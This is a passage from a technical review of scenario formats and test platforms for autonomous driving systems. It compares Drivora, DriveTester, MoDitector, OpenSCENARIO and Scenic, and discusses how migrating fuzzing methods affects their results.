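A method like that of Yan and colleagues would describe this lane change with named parameters, for example a starting gap of 20 metres, a speed of 10 m/s, a manoeuvre start time of 2 seconds, a duration of 3 seconds and a sideways distance of 3.5 metres. The search varies only these five numbers, and an adapter puts them into the formula to generate the list of waypoints.

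*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) instead describes each NPC vehicle with a series of speeds, one for every second, and a series of actions, each of which is driving straight, changing to the left lane or changing to the right lane. For the same car, the speed series would be 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, and the action series would begin with straight, straight, right. These series don't determine the curve of the lane change, so an adapter has to supply one. If it uses the same curve and a duration of three seconds, it writes the same entry as the first adapter.

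The two methods share only one parameter, speed, yet a single executor can run the output of both. This is good evidence for Cheng and colleagues' claim.

It also shows how much the adapter can affect the results. Suppose the second adapter draws the lane change as a straight diagonal. At t = 2.5 s the car is then 0.58 metres to the right, compared with 0.26 metres on the smooth curve. That 32-centimetre difference can change the score of a near miss even with the same search algorithm, so comparing two methods on a shared platform also means comparing their adapters.

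A tester also can't easily work backwards from the entry to a method's parameters. If someone moves the waypoint at x = 55 from y = 1.75 to y = 2.25, the entry is still valid, but no setting of the five parameters would make the smooth curve match it. The template is thus a unified definition in the sense that it stores individual scenarios in a common form. It does not unify the scenario space, meaning the set of scenarios that a method can search, which stays in the method and its adapter.

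### The scenario tuple in MoDitector

MoDitector already had much of this format a year earlier. Wang and colleagues define a scenario as

s = {𝔸, ℙ, 𝔼},

where 𝔸 is the ego vehicle's task (a start position and a destination), ℙ is the set of other objects, and 𝔼 is the set of weather parameters. ℙ includes NPC vehicles, pedestrians and static obstacles. Each object P has a list of waypoints W^P = {w₁, …, wₙ}, and each waypoint wᵢ has a location (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a velocity vᵢ.

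The lane change fits this tuple unchanged. Its nine waypoints form the list W^P for one object in ℙ, and 𝔸 contains the ego vehicle's start at (0, 3.5) and a destination further down the road. Drivora's template has the same central idea, a list of waypoints for everything that moves. It also splits ℙ into vehicles, walkers and obstacles, adds start times, traffic lights and the map region, and allows more than one ego vehicle.

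To compare MoDitector with AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, Wang and colleagues adapted the two older methods from Apollo and LGSVL to Pylot and CARLA. The need for this adaptation gave them a practical reason to want a common form for scenarios.

Their search also shows why it helps to store speeds and positions separately. MoDitector gives every scenario a score φ, which is higher when the scenario is closer to the kind of crash the tester wants. Before it changes a scenario, it computes

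λ = (φ_max − φ) / |φ_max − φ_min|

and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is larger than λ, it makes a small change, adding a little random noise to the weather and to the speeds at the waypoints. Otherwise it generates new routes, speeds and weather. If the scores so far range from 0 to 10, a scenario with a score of 8 has λ = 0.2 and therefore an 80% chance of a small change. In the lane-change entry, a small change might raise a speed from 10 to 10.4 m/s and leave every position where it was.

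Wang and colleagues tested how much each kind of change contributed when the target was Pylot's prediction module. The full method found an average of 75.3 suitable crashes, compared with 41.7 without the small changes and 27.3 without the large ones. Both kinds evidently help the search. But the experiment can't separate the effects of changing speeds and changing the weather, because MoDitector changed them together.

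### Behaviour that depends on the ego vehicle

The NPC vehicle can also follow a rule instead of a schedule. In this example, it starts to move over when the ego vehicle is 16 metres behind it. The gap starts at 20 metres, and the NPC vehicle still drives at 10 m/s.

If the ego vehicle drives at 12 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2 metres per second and reaches 16 metres after two seconds. The NPC vehicle then does exactly what the table describes. At 14 m/s the gap shrinks twice as fast, so the lane change should begin after one second. At 10 m/s the lane change should never begin.

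These three cases need three different waypoint lists, but an NPC entry can hold only one. Saving a list for every possible ego speed wouldn't help much, because an ADS changes its speed during the run and the tester doesn't know in advance how. The rule relates the NPC vehicle's movement to the ego vehicle's, so a waypoint list can record only what the rule produces in one case.

In DynNPC, each NPC vehicle follows rules to choose its manoeuvres during the run, based on the traffic lights and what the ego vehicle is doing. For example, it may slow down in front of the ego vehicle only if the two are at least 30 metres apart. It may follow a yielding, adversarial or overtaking strategy. Before the run, a genetic algorithm generates everything in the scenario except the NPC vehicles' trajectories, using crossover and mutation to improve scenarios. The Drivora template could store the ego vehicle's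 task, the weather and where each NPC vehicle starts, but not the NPC vehicles' routes, because they don't exist before the run. Lu and colleagues also ran DynNPC in CARLA, so the simulator isn't the cause of this limitation.

A tester could save the path each NPC vehicle took during a run and write it into the template. But that path would only record how the vehicle reacted to one ADS in one run, and the reactive behavior itself would be lost.

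Cheng and colleagues explicitly allow researchers to add entities and attributes to their template, so someone could add a field called "strategy" and set it to "overtaking". But that value isn't a low-level parameter that a simulator can carry out directly. The executor and any other tool that reads the file would need DynNPC's decision-making code to interpret it. The field would bring back the dependence on one group's software that the template is supposed to remove. A trigger distance would be a more modest addition. Drivora's repository lists triggers among its scenario elements, although the published template has no field for them.

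Unlike the template's other fields, which hold low-level parameters, the ego vehicle's configuration path refers to a whole driving program. A tester who wants traffic that reacts could therefore enter the other cars as additional ego vehicles and let the ADS drive them. These cars would respond to one another, but they would drive as the ADS does, so the tester couldn't make one of them cut in.

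The claim that all scenario spaces can be expressed in low-level parameters is therefore too broad, though it holds for the many methods that fix every NPC vehicle's movement before the run. Lu and colleagues, who criticise this practice, describe it as common in the search-based approaches they review. They compare their own method with AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor, among others.

### Fields that still belong to CARLA

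The template unifies test methods on one simulator, CARLA, but does not by itself make a scenario independent of it. Three of the template's fields use CARLA-specific terms.

The first is the town, "Town01", a CARLA map that every coordinate in the file depends on. Moving the lane change to a different simulator requires either a copy of the town or new waypoints on a similar road.

The second is the vehicle model. A name such as "lincoln.mkz2017" refers to a car in CARLA's library, so testers who change simulators have to find a substitute, as they would with an LGSVL script.

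Converting weather between simulators takes more than rescaling numbers. The template adopts CARLA's weather parameters, which cover cloudiness, precipitation, wind, fog and the sun. CARLA sets cloudiness on a scale from 0 to 100 and positions the sun by its angles. Lu and colleagues, who worked mainly in LGSVL, give rain, fog, wetness and cloudiness as numbers from 0 to 1 and the time as a whole hour from 0 to 23. Multiplying cloudiness by 100 converts the number, but the sky may still look different to a camera. The adapter also needs a date and a latitude to convert an hour such as 18 into a sun angle.

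Other fields, such as a start time of two seconds or a red phase of 12 seconds, are easier to move because they mean the same in any simulator. The adapter still has to find the right traffic light, though. This can be awkward even within CARLA because, according to scenario_runner's documentation, the lights in its towns have no unique identifiers.

The template doesn't cover Apollo, which isn't among the 12 driving systems that Drivora supports, although AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor both originally tested it. Cheng's *ApolloSimFuzz* provides a separate tool for Apollo. The project has "Drivora" in its title, but it runs on a different traffic simulator and so far offers only basic functions such as random testing.

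## How is an existing test method moved onto a shared platform?

A test method sends scenarios to its simulator and gets back the measurements from which it computes its fitness scores. DriveTester, which Cheng and colleagues published for Apollo in December 2024, has an adapter for each direction. The scenario adapter translates the method's scenarios, and the feedback adapter turns the recording of a run into the data that the method expects. In principle, the method's search algorithm stays unchanged.

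The rest of DriveTester is the same for every method. A short configuration file specifies the map, the ego vehicle's start and destination, the search method and its settings, and the oracle. The method generates a scenario, a lightweight traffic simulator runs it with Apollo driving the ego vehicle, and a recorder stores the state of every road user at each time step. The run stops as soon as the oracle detects a failure, so the search doesn't spend time on what happens afterward.

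### A bicycle ahead of the ego vehicle

Suppose a search method decides to add a bicycle in front of the ego vehicle. The numbers below are illustrative.

The simulator needs a position for the bicycle, so the adapter looks up the ego vehicle's starting lane and picks a point 20 metres along it. The bicycle also needs a size, and to make it move, the adapter lays waypoints along the lane and gives each a speed of 4 m/s. The original instruction specified neither the 20 metres nor the 4 m/s, so another programmer could just as correctly have put the bicycle 10 metres ahead or left it standing still.

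During the run, the simulator moves the bicycle along its waypoints with simple equations of motion and reports its position to Apollo. Suppose the ego vehicle catches up with the bicycle and brakes. At one moment it is driving at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 metres. A little later it is driving at 4 m/s with a gap of 3 metres, and then it drops back. How dangerous this run is considered to be depends on the test method, so the feedback adapter has to supply the measure of danger that the method uses.

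BehAVExplor's collision score is the smallest distance between the two, so 3 metres. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *AV-FUZZER*, use what they call the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop.

Here d_safe is how far the vehicle can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. The fitness score is the smallest δ in the run. With comfortable braking at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s and 2 metres to stop from 4 m/s. If the adapter uses the gap as d_safe, δ is 2.5 metres at the first moment and 1 metre at the second, so the score is 1 metre.

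DriveFuzz scores the quality of the driving as well. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, compute

score = −(n_accel + n_brake + n_turn + n_over + n_under + c/md).

The first three terms count hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. The next two count oversteer and understeer, in which the car turns more or less sharply than it should for the steering angle. The last term contains a weight c and md, the smallest distance to another road user. The search favours low scores, which indicate reckless or clumsy driving.

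A feedback adapter can unintentionally change the result of this formula, because DriveFuzz measures hard braking by counting frames. Every frame in which the car brakes at 0.6 g or more adds one to n_brake. One second of such braking therefore adds 20 at 20 frames a second but only 10 at 10 frames a second, while c/md stays the same. A new simulator with a different time step would change how much hard braking counts relative to near misses, even with the same algorithm. BehAVExplor's measure of behaviour is less exposed to this problem because the method first converts every recording to a fixed step of 0.1 seconds.

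### Did the methods still perform as before?

Cheng and colleagues ran five methods on DriveTester for two hours each in two scenarios, a left turn and a junction crossing, and concluded that the platform "maintains the performance of existing testing tools". Their paper gives no results from the methods' original platforms to compare against, so this conclusion is unsupported. The results do show that the migrated methods run and find violations.

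The closest thing to a measurement from before the move is in the 2023 BehAVExplor paper. Cheng and colleagues ran four of the same methods in LGSVL with Apollo 6.0, for 12 hours at a time, and averaged the violations over five repetitions. Their scenarios included a left turn and a straight drive across a junction, both without traffic lights.

| Method | Left turn, LGSVL (12 h) | Left turn, DriveTester (2 h) | Junction, LGSVL (12 h) | Junction, DriveTester (2 h) |
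|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.4 | 44 | 37.8 | 40 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 48.4 | 48 | 33.8 | 54 |
| BehAVExplor | 78.0 | 55 | 63.6 | 69 |
| SAMOTA | 38.8 | 46 | 27.2 | 50 |
| DriveFuzz | – | 32 | – | 30 |

BehAVExplor ranks first in every column, which is mildly encouraging. At the junction, its lead over random search is about the same on both platforms, at roughly 70%, but on the left turn it shrinks from 127% to 25%. SAMOTA goes from well below random search to above it at the junction. DriveFuzz, which has no LGSVL results, found fewer violations than random search in both DriveTester scenarios. A guided search doing worse than random search suggests a problem in either the migration or the way the test counts violations.

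The two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable. The roads may differ. The LGSVL counts cover collisions, illegal line crossings and failures to reach the destination, but the DriveTester paper doesn't specify which violations it counts. It also doesn't mention repeated runs, so a difference such as 46 versus 44 may be due to chance.

AV-Fuzzer's original results make the two-hour test look even stranger. Li and colleagues needed 177 minutes to find their first violation on a freeway and 162 minutes on an urban road, so a two-hour test would have found none. In ten hours on each road, AV-Fuzzer found 5 and 8 violations, against 0 and 1 for random search. On DriveTester, the totals for the two scenarios are 102 and 84. AV-Fuzzer had already fallen behind random search at the LGSVL junction in 2023, so the move to DriveTester may not explain the lost advantage. The 2023 result could be due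 to the newer version of Apollo, the different roads or a stronger form of random search. Li and colleagues' random search generated new manoeuvres for every scenario, while the one in the BehAVExplor paper altered existing test cases.

The total number of violations is also the wrong measure for BehAVExplor, which is meant to find different kinds of failure rather than repeat the same one. When Cheng and colleagues removed the part that rewards new behaviour, the total in the left-turn scenario rose from 78.0 to 87.8, but the number of distinct violations fell from 8.0 to 4.6. The total also rose in their other three scenarios. A migration that lost this reward, BehAVExplor's main idea, could therefore look better in DriveTester's results than a correct one.

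### What the adapters leave behind

Cheng and colleagues don't discuss DriveFuzz's low numbers, but its original design suggests some explanations. Kim and colleagues built it for CARLA, where it changes the weather and adds vehicles, pedestrians and invisible puddles, which are patches of road with very little grip. DriveTester bypasses perception, so rain, fog and a low sun don't change what Apollo receives. DriveTester's simple equations of motion probably don't model tyre slip. If they don't, puddles have no effect, and counting oversteer and understeer does little to guide the search.

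The person who writes the adapter must then decide whether it should accept DriveFuzz's weather and puddle changes. If it does, DriveFuzz spends part of its two hours rerunning effectively the same scenario, but if it drops them, the platform tests a reduced version of DriveFuzz.

DriveFuzz also moves on to another starting scenario once the current one produces a failure. This makes sense when there are many starting scenarios (Kim and colleagues used 40), but it puts DriveFuzz at a disadvantage when tools are compared by how many violations they find from a single one. It is unclear whether the DriveTester version kept this rule.

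The clearest loss is the ability to reproduce faults in perception. Kim and colleagues found 17 new bugs in Autoware, seven of them in sensing or perception. In one, the car reaches the bottom of a steep hill, its lidar detects the flat road ahead, and Autoware mistakes the road for a huge obstacle and stops permanently. No scenario in DriveTester can reproduce a fault like this, because the simulator sends a list of real objects that doesn't include the road surface.

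AV-Fuzzer also loses the ability to test perception when it moves to DriveTester, because its original tests gave Apollo simulated sensor data. According to Kim and colleagues, one of the five types of crash it found occurred because Apollo mistook two neighbouring vehicles for one. DriveTester would give Apollo the two vehicles as separate objects. BehAVExplor loses nothing, since it already bypassed perception in LGSVL, where slow lidar rendering delayed the sensor data. Bypassing perception is a reasonable way to test planning, and Cheng's *ApolloSimFuzz* still does it, using what the project's description calls "perfect perception results". But a violation count from such a platform measures how well a method finds faults in Apollo's decisions, which is only part of what AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz were designed to do.

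The move from manoeuvres to waypoints may also matter. In LGSVL, AV-Fuzzer issued commands such as "change to the left lane" or "reach this speed", and the simulator worked out how the vehicle moved. On DriveTester, these commands have to be converted into waypoints. Li and colleagues decided against describing each vehicle's path with a few waypoints because, in a detailed simulation, this "significantly distorts the experiments". Closely spaced waypoints might avoid the problem. In 2023, the BehAVExplor paper described AV-Fuzzer as a method that changes waypoints, so the conversion probably predates DriveTester.

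A method's settings can also change when it is moved. Li and colleagues tried different probabilities for mutation and crossover and chose 0.3 and 0.4, which led to violations fastest in their setup. DriveTester's sample configuration for AV-Fuzzer sets what appear to be the same two probabilities to 0.6. New values may well suit the new platform better, but a comparison of AV-Fuzzer with BehAVExplor on that platform partly reflects how well each was tuned.

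### Drivora's three parts

CARLA produces camera and lidar data, so tests in Drivora can again find perception faults. One of Cheng and colleagues' demonstrations shows a fault that DriveTester could not have found. A driving system built on a vision-language model (a neural network that processes both images and text) stands still for a long time because it has mistaken a speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

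Drivora separates the search engine, the executor and the autonomous driving system (ADS), which communicate through fixed, shared interfaces. Each test method and each ADS needs only one connection, so five methods and 12 ADSs need 17 connections instead of the 60 required to connect every method directly to every ADS.

Every ADS has to provide two functions. The first, `setup_env()`, prepares the simulator, the vehicles under the ADS's control and the ADS itself. The second, `run_step()`, advances the simulation by one step and returns the ADS's control commands. The executor calls `run_step()` again and again until the scenario ends, and at each step it saves a record called `scene_obs`:

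| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| `step` | number of the simulation step |
| `timestamp` | simulated time |
| `egos` | states of the ego vehicles |
| `other_actors` | states of the other road users and the traffic lights |
| `agent_logs` | internal logs of the ADS |

The fitness function and the oracle use these records. For the bicycle scenario, `egos` and `other_actors` are enough to compute the smallest gap. If the ego vehicle hits the bicycle, `agent_logs` may also show whether the ADS failed to detect the bicycle or detected it and planned badly, depending on what that ADS writes to its log.

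The search engine follows the usual cycle of mutating, running, scoring and selecting scenarios, and researchers can replace any of these steps. It generates N scenarios at a time and divides them among K copies of CARLA, each in its own container (an isolated software environment). Cheng and colleagues report that the number of scenarios completed in a given time grows almost linearly with K, but they give no figures.

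Parallel runs speed up some methods more than others. SAMOTA spends much of its time training and using the models that approximate its fitness function. In 12-hour tests in LGSVL, Cheng and colleagues found that SAMOTA used 6.26 hours for simulation and 5.74 hours for other computation, while random search used 11.30 and 0.70 hours. If a second container halved the simulation time and left the rest unchanged, random search would complete 1.9 times as many runs in 12 hours, but SAMOTA only about 1.35 times as many. The ranking of the methods could therefore depend on the number of containers.

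Parallel runs can also change a method's algorithm. The original BehAVExplor runs one scenario, updates its scores and then chooses the next. If four scenarios run in parallel, it has to choose all four before it has the result of any of them.

### Twelve driving systems and five methods

According to Cheng and colleagues' project page, nine of the 12 driving systems are end-to-end, two build on vision-language models, and one, Pylot, is a chain of modules. Many of them depend on conflicting software libraries, so Drivora installs each in its own environment. The installation command also takes a version of the CARLA simulator, which should be the one used for that driving system. Two driving systems may therefore run in different versions of the simulator, and a tester comparing their scores would have to rule out the version as the cause of any difference.

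The five methods are AV-Fuzzer, BehAVExplor, SAMOTA, random search, and random search with several ego vehicles. The Drivora paper calls all five state-of-the-art, though that label is too strong for the two random search methods. DriveFuzz is not included, which is surprising because it was originally a CARLA tool. The project page makes a weaker claim about the migrated methods than the DriveTester paper does. It describes them as prototypes that follow each paper's core methodology and are "not guaranteed to be fully identical to the original implementations".

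Drivora's published results are individual cases: a side collision at a junction, a front collision, the misread speed-limit sign, and a traffic jam caused by the driving system itself. Cheng and colleagues present them as demonstrations and plan systematic experiments across methods and driving systems. No such study seems to have appeared yet, so although Drivora makes it possible to compare methods fairly, its results don't show which one is best.

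*From Research to Practice* (2026) reports what industry practitioners thought of AutoFuzz, a search method that uses the rules of a simulator's commands to generate valid scenarios. They found it promising but said that adoption depends partly on a unified framework for evaluating and comparing such methods. Many of their scenarios also come from recorded drives and can't be freely changed with their tools, a problem that Drivora doesn't solve.

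### Tests with several ADS-driven vehicles

The jam in Drivora's demonstrations is a deadlock among three vehicles, all driven by the same ADS. A test with a single ego vehicle can't reveal this kind of failure, because it occurs only when several vehicles run the same cautious ADS.

An oracle for deadlocks is harder to write than one for collisions, since a stationary car may just be waiting at a red light. STCLocker, the deadlock search from 2025, draws a wait-for graph, in which every ADS-driven vehicle is a point and an arrow from vehicle i to vehicle j means that i is waiting for j. Cheng and colleagues add an arrow when two conditions hold:

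Φ_edge(i → j) = Φ_stop(i) ∧ Φ_intent(i, j).

Φ_stop(i) is true if vehicle i has stayed below a very low speed, such as 0.01 m/s, for a minimum time. Φ_intent(i, j) is true if the paths predicted from the earlier motion of vehicles i and j overlap in space and time. A deadlock is a closed loop of arrows. If A waits for B, B for C and C for A, none of them can move. If C is instead waiting for a green light, there is no loop and the queue will clear.

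This oracle needs only positions, headings and speeds over time, so it should work with any ADS that Drivora supports. Cheng and colleagues tested STCLocker in CARLA with two systems, Roach and OpenCDA, and found 188.2 deadlock scenarios, against 58.8 for the better of two baselines. The baselines were random search and DoppelTest, which also puts several ADS-driven vehicles on the road, but to find faults in individual vehicles and identify which one is responsible for a violation. DoppelTest originally tested Apollo, so this comparison too included a migrated method, which wasn't designed to find deadlocks.

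Moving an ordinary search method to several ego vehicles requires redefining what it searches for. AV-Fuzzer looks for situations where a single ego vehicle has a low safety potential. With three ego vehicles, whoever adapts the method has to decide whether to use the lowest value, the average, or only the gaps between ego vehicles. Drivora's random search for several ego vehicles uses the distance between them, which suits a search for collisions but is of little use for finding deadlocks.

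### How to check that it is still the same method

SAMOTA is the best candidate for a proper test because Drivora uses the same simulator as the original, CARLA, and includes the same driving system, Pylot. A research group could run the original SAMOTA and Drivora's version with the same versions of Pylot and CARLA on the same road, so that only the implementation and the scenario format would differ. AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor would be harder to check this way because their original implementations need LGSVL.

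The group could first compare the two versions without a simulator. Given the same starting scenarios, random numbers and invented scores, both should propose the same next scenarios. If they don't, the algorithm itself has changed.

To check the adapters, the group could then run 100 scenarios from the original SAMOTA in both their original form and Drivora's format, and compare the scores. The scores needn't match exactly, but the same scenarios should come out as the most dangerous. If a cut-in ranks first in the original and fortieth in Drivora, the two searches will soon explore different scenarios.

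The group then runs full searches, perhaps 20 with each version, plus random search in both formats. Suppose the original finds 30 violations to random search's 20, and Drivora's version finds 45 to random search's 30. Both counts have risen by half, but SAMOTA still finds 1.5 times as many violations as random search. If Drivora's version and random search both find 45, that advantage has gone, even though the migrated method finds more violations than the original did. The group should count distinct failures as well as totals, and it should decide in advance how large a difference between the versions it will accept. Failing to find a significant difference wouldn't be enough to show that the versions match, since a handful of noisy runs would often miss a real one.

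An easier check, which works even when the original platform is no longer available, is to replace the feedback scores with random numbers and see whether the method performs worse. Kim and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the original DriveFuzz, which found an average of 19 misbehaviours in six hours on Autoware with its feedback and 10 without. If the DriveTester version found about 30 violations with either real or random scores, its feedback would not be guiding the search, and the feedback adapter would be the first place to look for the fault.

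## How do standard formats and scenario languages pursue the same aim?

Drivora gives research groups a shared scenario format for one simulator. Car makers and their suppliers, who use many simulators, began work on a shared format years earlier. Their format, OpenSCENARIO, belongs to ASAM, a non-profit body whose members include car makers, suppliers, software vendors and research institutes. The name now covers two standards, an XML file format and a domain-specific language (DSL), which are incompatible with each other according to ASAM's *Backward compatibility*. Researchers have also written scenario languages, such as Scenic.

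All of these let an author describe a cut-in without listing the car's positions. A program then has to work out the positions, and that program largely determines how easily a scenario moves to another simulator.

### A lane change as an XML event

ASAM (2026) released version 1.4.0 of OpenSCENARIO XML in May. A file lists the road users, sets their starting positions and speeds, and uses a storyboard to describe what happens next. The storyboard's upper levels, such as stories and acts, help organise long scenarios but hold only one item each in a simple cut-in. Each event within them has a trigger that starts one or more actions, such as a lane change.

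This event produces the lane change from the waypoint example:

```xml
<Event name="CutIn" priority="override">
  <Action name="MoveRight">
    <PrivateAction><LateralAction><LaneChangeAction>
      <LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="cubic"
          dynamicsDimension="time" value="3"/>
      <LaneChangeTarget>
        <RelativeTargetLane entityRef="npc_1" value="-1"/>
      </LaneChangeTarget>
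    </LaneChangeAction></LateralAction></PrivateAction>
  </Action>
  <StartTrigger><ConditionGroup>
    <Condition name="AfterTwoSeconds" delay="0" conditionEdge="none">
      <ByValueCondition>
        <SimulationTimeCondition value="2" rule="greaterThan"/>
      </ByValueCondition>
    </Condition>
  </ConditionGroup></StartTrigger>
</Event>
```

After two seconds, the NPC vehicle takes three seconds to move one lane to the right. The `cubic` shape starts and ends with no sideways speed, so it gives the same curve as the waypoints. The value −1 means right because ASAM's y axis points to the left of the car.

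The event doesn't contain a lane width, so on a road with 3.2-metre lanes the car would move 3.2 metres, to the middle of its new lane, whereas the waypoints would take it 30 centimetres too far.

An author can also replace the time condition with a distance condition, so that the NPC vehicle starts changing lanes when the ego vehicle is 16 metres behind it. A waypoint list can't express this rule. The distance can be a named parameter, so a search can try 15 or 17 metres without rewriting the file.

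### Trajectories, actions and controllers

Triggered actions are one of three ways to control an NPC vehicle in OpenSCENARIO XML. The other two are a trajectory and a controller.

In the ASAM standard, the closest equivalent to a Drivora route is a trajectory. ASAM's *Actions* describes it as a series of points with optional times and a method of interpolating between them. Version 1.4 also allows speeds or accelerations to be set at the points, according to the changelog in ASAM's *Introduction*. The standard specifies how the car follows the points more exactly than Drivora's published description does. ASAM's *Action tables* defines a "follow" mode, in which a controller uses the trajectory to steer, and a "position" mode, which moves the car along the trajectory itself.

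A controller is a program that drives the vehicle. According to ASAM's *Controllers*, the default controller carries out actions exactly as written, while a user-defined controller may interpret them in its own way. DynNPC's decision-making code could be a user-defined controller. But the standard leaves driver models out, so the scenario file would contain only a reference to the code, and other groups would still need the code.

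The `SynchronizeAction` action lets NPC vehicles react in a limited way without a custom controller. It adjusts an NPC vehicle's speed so that it reaches one point when the ego vehicle reaches another. If the ego vehicle is 60 metres from a junction and drives at 12 m/s, it will arrive in five seconds, so an NPC vehicle 50 metres away drives at 10 m/s. If the ego vehicle slows to 10 m/s straight away, it will need six seconds, and the NPC vehicle slows to about 8.3 m/s. STCLocker adjusts start times for a similar purpose, but it does so before the run and can't correct for what the ADS does later.

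OpenSCENARIO also lets scenario writers specify actions for the ego vehicle. This is useful for trying out a scenario but takes decisions away from the ADS. Queiroz, Berger and Czarnecki's *GeoScenario* presents an XML-based language, built on the OpenStreetMap format, that rules this out. Scenario writers place triggers on the road, and a passing vehicle sets off actions by other road users. The ego vehicle may set off a trigger but can't be its target, according to GeoScenario's *Scenario Orchestration*. The ego vehicle receives only a starting state and a destination, so that the scenario doesn't depend on a particular driving system.

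### Roads in a separate file

OpenSCENARIO relies on a separate file to describe the road, typically in OpenDRIVE, ASAM's format for roads, lanes, junctions and signs. A scenario can then place a car by road number, lane number and distance along the road. This avoids errors caused by simulators using different coordinate axes, but the road numbers are specific to one map, so the scenario still needs that map or one with the same numbering.

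A shared road file also helps to keep the visible street consistent with the lane data. BMW, whose simulation centre has 14 simulators, wanted its 3D models to match the lane data in its simulation software. ASAM reports that the company imported OpenDRIVE files into RoadRunner, a road editor from MathWorks, and generated the models from them. However, the format doesn't cover everything that a camera would record. For example, an author can reference the 3D model of a speed-limit sign only through user-defined data, according to ASAM's *Introduction* to OpenDRIVE. Another simulator may not be able to interpret that data.

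### What simulators do with the file

ASAM divides a simulation into a director, which interprets the scenario file, and a simulator core, which contains everything else. It doesn't standardise the interface between them, so each simulator needs its own director. These directors support different versions and different parts of the standard.

CARLA's scenario_runner supports version 1.0 of ASAM OpenSCENARIO XML, which dates from March 2020. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) notes that Scenario Simulator v2, Autoware's test framework, supports only version 1.2. The Driving Scenario Designer exports versions 1.0 and 1.1, according to MathWorks' *Export Driving Scenario to ASAM OpenSCENARIO XML File*. In 2024, the open-source player esmini also supported versions 1.0 and 1.1, with limited coverage by its own description. A trajectory with a speed at each point needs version 1.4, which is newer than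 any of these.

The lane-change event above would not run as specified in CARLA, even though version 1.0 has lane changes. scenario_runner makes every lane change a straight diagonal and measures its length as a distance. If it uses the number in the file without converting it, three seconds becomes three metres, and a car at 10 m/s crosses the lane in 0.3 seconds. The tester would have to write 30 metres, and the car would still follow a diagonal instead of the smooth curve. scenario_runner also doesn't support `SynchronizeAction` or trajectories with times.

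Some of these gaps change the scenario without warning. If a file names a vehicle that CARLA doesn't have, scenario_runner substitutes a default vehicle of the same category and ignores the dimensions in the file. LGSVL stopped with an error instead, which was less convenient but safer.

Extensions cause the opposite problem, because a file can follow the standard and still depend on one simulator. The simulator openPASS reads driver settings from its own catalogue file, which the standard doesn't define. The standard also permits custom commands, but ASAM notes that a scenario using them runs only on simulators that support them.

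Exchanging scenarios between tools does work in simpler cases. The car supplier Aptiv reconstructed lane changes and cut-ins from recorded sensor data, exported them from RoadRunner as OpenSCENARIO XML and ran them in esmini. ASAM's article presents this as a success but gives no figures for how closely the movements matched. ASAM also acknowledges that different simulators may produce different results from the same file.

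The standard doesn't define pass or fail, so it gives simulators no shared way to express a test's verdict. scenario_runner works around this by letting testers put its own checks, such as `criteria_CollisionTest`, in the condition that ends a scenario. Other simulators don't define that name, so a tester who moves the file to one of them has to write the check again.

### Scenic: a program that generates scenes

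A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes. Each time it runs, it draws one scene at random. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, show an example in which a car appears up to five metres to either side of the ego vehicle and 7 to 12 metres ahead. For the cut-in, a tester could write:

```
npc = new Car at ego offset by -3.5 @ Range(15, 25)
```

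This puts the NPC vehicle in the left lane, 15 to 25 metres ahead. The author can require a condition, such as a car being inside a junction, to hold in every scene or with at least a given probability. Scenic discards scenes that break the rules, including those in which two cars overlap.

Scenic defines movement through behaviours, which combine driving routines with rules for interrupting them. An NPC vehicle can follow its lane until the ego vehicle comes within 16 metres and then change lanes, so Scenic can express the reactive cut-in too. A search can also choose values from the ranges instead of drawing them at random. In an example from *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), the other car's speed ranges from 7 to 10 m/s, and the distance at which the ego vehicle brakes ranges from 10 to 20 metres.

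Scenic works with several driving simulators, including CARLA and MetaDrive, but a program doesn't automatically work in all of them. Each program loads a model of one simulator near the top, and Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that the available behaviours, actions, weather settings and vehicle models vary between simulators. Their own example uses "vehicle.volkswagen.t2", a CARLA name. The published scenarios from ChatScene, a tool that assembles Scenic programs with a language model, also use Scenic 2 syntax, which causes problems in the current release.

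Even a program with correct syntax may fail to produce a scenario. Bauerfeind and colleagues cite a language model fine-tuned to write Scenic. Its programs compiled 99.9% of the time, but only 58.7% of the compiled programs produced a valid CARLA simulation.

### Connecting Scenic to Autoware

Ito and Azumi wanted to use Scenic with Autoware in AWSIM, a simulator built on the Unity game engine. Scenic had no interface for this combination, and its road rules didn't work at first because Scenic reads OpenDRIVE maps, while Autoware and AWSIM use the Lanelet2 format. Their toolchain, VAST, builds lane areas from the lane boundaries in the Lanelet2 file and passes them to Scenic as roads, junctions, pavements and crossings.

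Timing was the other difficulty, since Scenic and Scenario Simulator v2 were each designed to control the simulation. In VAST, Scenic controls the timing. At each step, it sends the NPC vehicles' actions to Scenario Simulator v2, which carries them out and advances the clock by one step. Scenic then receives the new positions. The ego vehicle gets only a start and a destination, and Autoware drives it.

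Ito and Azumi tested the toolchain at a junction where buildings block the view. They counted a run as an edge case if the time to collision fell below three seconds or if the two road users passed through the same point less than two seconds apart. With NPC vehicles at random positions and random delays, 10 of 25 runs were edge cases. When the program restricted the starting area and released the NPC vehicle as the ego vehicle approached, 20 of 25 runs were edge cases. The time needed per edge case fell from 259.7 to 110.4 seconds.

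This is good evidence that the connection works and that Scenic's constraints are useful. It is less clear which constraint helped, because the NPC vehicles in the restricted version also drove faster, averaging 11.5 m/s compared with 7.5 m/s.

A second experiment used a shared scenario distribution to compare Autoware using only its own sensors with Autoware using extra data from simulated roadside sensors. Ito and Azumi ran each setup 50 times with matched random seeds, and collisions fell from 39 to 20 with the extra data. Because the scenarios came from the same distribution in both setups, differences in the choice of scenarios are unlikely to explain the drop.

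Ito and Azumi used Scenic as the language, but to make the connection they had to add the map conversion, the messages and the control of time themselves. Someone would have to repeat that work for another simulator.

### Describing only the start and the end

OpenSCENARIO DSL, which ASAM (2026) updated to version 2.2.0 in March, goes further than Scenic in leaving out details. With constraints only on its start and end, the cut-in might look like this:

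```
scenario traffic.cut_in:
    ego: car
    npc: car

    do parallel():
        ego.drive()
        npc.drive() with:
            lane(left_of: ego, at: start)
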